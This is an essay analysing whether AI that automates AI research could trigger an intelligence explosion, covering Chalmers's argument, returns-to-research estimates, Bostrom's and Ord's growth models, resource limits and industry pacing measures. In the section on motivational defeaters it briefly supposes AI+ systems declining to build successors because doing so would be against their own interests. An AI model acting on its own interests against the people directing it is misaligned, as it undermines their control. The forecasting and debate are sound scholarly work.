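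Tadepalli therefore divides progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a large surplus of work on some cannot make up for a shortage on others.

An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do, but progress is limited by the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same computing power is spread across all of them, and the supply of AI labor doesn't grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines whether growth eventually accelerates.

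Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth mainly from the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates based on training, this gives growth of 0.92 per year. Research labor grew at 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons and estimates how research work is distributed between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. Tadepalli then attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to software and puts the capability returns at 3.45.

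Both numbers are above 1 but very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of them, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the choice of input ranges. It also leaves out simulations just below the threshold, many of which would for a long time produce growth almost as fast as those just above it.

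Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, and this result is more robust. Efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

The division only partly solves the problem that motivated it. If AI becomes better than the best human at a task, such as choosing research directions, the model counts this as an efficiency gain, as though the AI had merely become cheaper, so quantity can still replace quality within a task. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole, but acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. This omission affects the stage where Chalmers needs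 the proportionality thesis, because AI+ is by definition more intelligent than any human.

### Efficiency and intelligence

Ord raises the more general problem that nobody using these models has yet modeled an intelligence explosion. When A measures efficiency, the model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labor explosion, in which the same computing power supplies more and more research work. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two.

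The models contain a proportionality assumption, L = CA, but it is much safer than Chalmers's. If software needs half as much computing power to do the same work, the same hardware can do twice as much of it. This is close to true by definition, while Chalmers's thesis about intelligence is not. An r above 1 would better support his fallback of adding speed and numbers.

To test the thesis itself, economists would have to include intelligence in the equation as both an input to research and its output. Ho and Whitfill note that there is very little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is as productive as two researchers or a hundred. If small gains in intelligence make researchers much more productive, the true r is higher than current estimates. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than the efficiency these studies measure, so using it as the output would lower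 r.

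## How quickly could AI+ lead to AI++, and what could prevent it?

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each generation's gain in intelligence and doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That is about four years if a generation takes a month and 490 years if it takes a decade.

### What "soon after" means

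Chalmers claims only that AI++ would follow AI+ within decades, but he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, and he mentions that some people expect the step to take days or less. He relies on faster hardware to keep the generations short.

For 49 generations to fit into 30 years, each has to take about seven months on average. Faster hardware helps more if designers spend most of their time thinking than if they spend most of it waiting for a chip factory or the result of an experiment. Chalmers distrusts hardware trends as a guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because he thinks the main difficulty is finding the right algorithms. The same difficulty could slow the later generations too.

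The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to matter, because intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores rise by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, and cultural development adds to this. Given enough time, these trends would lead to AI++ on their own. Chalmers replied that Hanson ignores the time limit. Three points per decade is 90 points in 300 years, which would at best bring people to the level of AI+. On the usual IQ scale, only about one person in a billion scores 90 points above average, so the average person then would roughly match the most intelligent people alive today.

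Chalmers grants that economic and cultural development may be more powerful than the Flynn effect. But by Hanson's account, this development took about 100,000 years to produce a gain comparable to the gap between mouse and human, and Chalmers sees no argument that a similar gain could come within centuries. Economic growth has sped up before, with farming and again with industry. Another acceleration would need a cause, however, and the obvious candidate is AI that does research, which is the mechanism Chalmers himself proposes.

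### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included time explicitly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad gives his formula as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

In Bostrom's example, a constant amount of human effort at first doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. Since the same effort adds more and more units, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. The system then starts to contribute to its own design, in proportion to its intelligence. From that point, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if the system initially contributes as much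 effort as the people do. With intelligence I starting at 1, the equation is

dI/dt = c(1 + I) × I, with c = (ln 2)/18 per month.

Here c(1 + I) is the combined effort, and multiplying by I is the same as dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I. The result depends almost entirely on the recalcitrance term. The table changes only how recalcitrance varies with intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to a thousandfold increase |
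|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

The three cases look similar at first, so it would be hard to tell from the first doubling which one holds. The middle case involves no infinity but still meets Chalmers's timescale of "within decades".

Thorstad objects that Bostrom misreads the history of hardware. Research effort was not constant, because each doubling of chip capacity came to require eighteen times as much of it, and Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance rose. But recalcitrance is effort per unit of capacity, not effort per doubling, and later doublings add far more units. Over the 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000, which is not far from what Bostrom assumes. Thorstad's better objection is that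 chip capacity is not intelligence. If intelligence grew much more slowly than chip capacity, the history of chips doesn't show that intelligence became easier to increase.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

Bostrom's equation reaches infinity partly because it treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. Ord points out that real improvement comes in rounds, and a better system can't help until someone has finished building it. He calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

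- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up without bound.

Suppose the rounds of improvement take ½ year, ¼ year, ⅛ year and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into one year, so ability becomes infinite within the year even if each round adds only one point. If the rounds instead take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total time is infinite, so only finitely many are complete by any given date. Ability is then finite at every date however large the gains are, even if a system at level A multiplies its ability by 2 to the power A in each round.

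A fixed minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time. If every generation takes at least three months, at most 40 fit into a decade, and 40 finite gains add up to a finite total. Growth can still be very fast. In Chalmers's combined example of speed and intelligence, the generation time starts at two years and halves with each generation, while intelligence rises by 10% each time. The next table shows the same example with a minimum generation time.

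| Shortest possible generation | Time to a hundredfold increase | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years | unlimited |
| 1 month | 7.5 years | 214% |
| 3 months | 15 years | 46% |
| 1 year | 50 years | 10% |
| 2 years | 98 years | 5% |

With a minimum of three months, the hundredfold increase takes almost four times as long but still happens within decades. Chalmers needs only a finite increase, and he uses "singularity" to mean machines designing better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Ord's theorem therefore rules out the most extreme forecasts under realistic conditions, but it does not refute the amplification premise.

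Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that surrounds its model. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements soon if the rest stays the same. Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. He also warns that steady growth could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

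For now, the most important minimum is probably the time it takes to train a model. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much this would limit an intelligence explosion. Developers might get around this limit by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding training methods that reach the same ability sooner. It is unclear how far either approach can go. Each generation also takes time for research before the training run and testing after it.

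### Disasters and shortages

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, where circumstances prevent intelligent systems from using their abilities, and motivational ones, where nobody wants to use those abilities or someone prevents their use. Disasters are situational defeaters, and Chalmers cannot rule out that a global war or a nanotechnology accident will end technological progress before AI+ arrives, or that AI systems will cause a disaster.

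The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that catastrophe is likely to come before AI++. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that if superintelligence is likely to arise, superintelligent beings will probably create far more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Prinz added that our creators would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, without watching them, and collect statistics at the end. An unwatched simulation poses little danger to its creators, so they would have little reason to shut it down.

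Prinz also suggested that humanity might destroy itself in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers didn't dispute this, because he concludes only that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters. That condition protects the argument but makes it less useful as a forecast, because the argument can be sound even if a likely catastrophe makes AI++ unlikely.

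Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources such as energy, though he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. In a footnote, he says that a lack of resources might count as a defeater or might mean that the system never had the capacity in the first place, but that the difference doesn't matter much for his purposes.

Whether an obstacle is a defeater or makes the premise false matters for deciding whether the argument has failed. Suppose an AI+ knows how to build a better successor but needs ten times as many chips as its owner has. If other companies have that many, the shortage looks like an unfavorable circumstance, so it is a defeater and doesn't make the premise false. If the design needs more chips than the world could ever make, it is more natural to say that the AI+ cannot build the successor, which makes the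 premise false. The answer to whether AI++ will arrive is the same in both cases.

Computing power may be the main shortage in AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. A 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, as Chan and colleagues summarize it, suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better.

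The evidence on data is also mixed. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Results in AI research can often be checked quickly too, but biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. A shortage of data could therefore hold back some abilities while leaving AI research largely unaffected.

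### Unwillingness, prevention and delay

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it, though it isn't obvious that they could do so indefinitely. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, because people designed them that way or because they realize that building successors would be against their interests.

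A defender of the argument could respond that one AI+ that greatly values building better AI would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but that if it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to control it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an AI+ for this purpose, an "AI Nanny" that would stop anyone from building another AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so someone would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary system by the time the nanny was ready.

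Competition also makes prevention difficult. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the government would not try to stop AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe the same pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development.

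Fear of the outcome also doesn't necessarily make people unwilling to build it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet the group was split over whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers must not cross. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions may not hold for the field.

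Anthropic is a current example of a company choosing to slow down. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes two measures. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the delay is for better security and alignment and that no incident prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities.

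The waiting period would have only a small effect, according to one outside estimate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei proposes for the industry would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These numbers depend on a model of very fast progress, and a slower forecast could give different ones.

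Neither measure is a defeater in Chalmers's sense, because a defeater must prevent systems from using their abilities, not just delay them. Even a 126-day delay makes little difference to a claim about decades. The waiting period does affect the generation time, and a mandatory wait before any new model could join the research would set a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes. That would rule out infinite growth without making growth slow, as the table of minimums shows.

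Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop, not slow down a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also favors a pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. One company stopping would not prevent AI++ while its competitors continued, but a lasting international agreement could, and it would count as a motivational defeater as long as countries kept to it.

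### Growth in the wrong ability

Even if nothing interferes with an explosion in one ability, the other abilities people care about may not increase with it. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. For example, programming ability might increase enormously while the ability to solve scientific or social problems, fight wars or make peace improves very little. Chalmers thinks it is an open question how strongly these abilities are connected, but he suspects that enough of them would increase together to make the explosion interesting.

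Chalmers's formal argument requires only loose tracking, where a second ability rises without limit as the first increases, but perhaps very slowly. Suppose that each doubling of programming ability raises social skill by 1%. Social skill then doubles after about 70 doublings of programming ability. If programming ability grows by 10% per generation, this takes about 507 generations, or about 127 years at three months per generation.

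Ord describes a more extreme case, where one ability grows without limit and another levels off. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Where there is no clear way to score an answer, more computing power may not help beyond some point, and current methods might never match people. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean only perfect reliability on that type of computer task. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

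An explosion of this kind could still have serious effects. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and computer hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond to its other abilities. But a machine that far surpassed people only at programming would not obviously be AI++.
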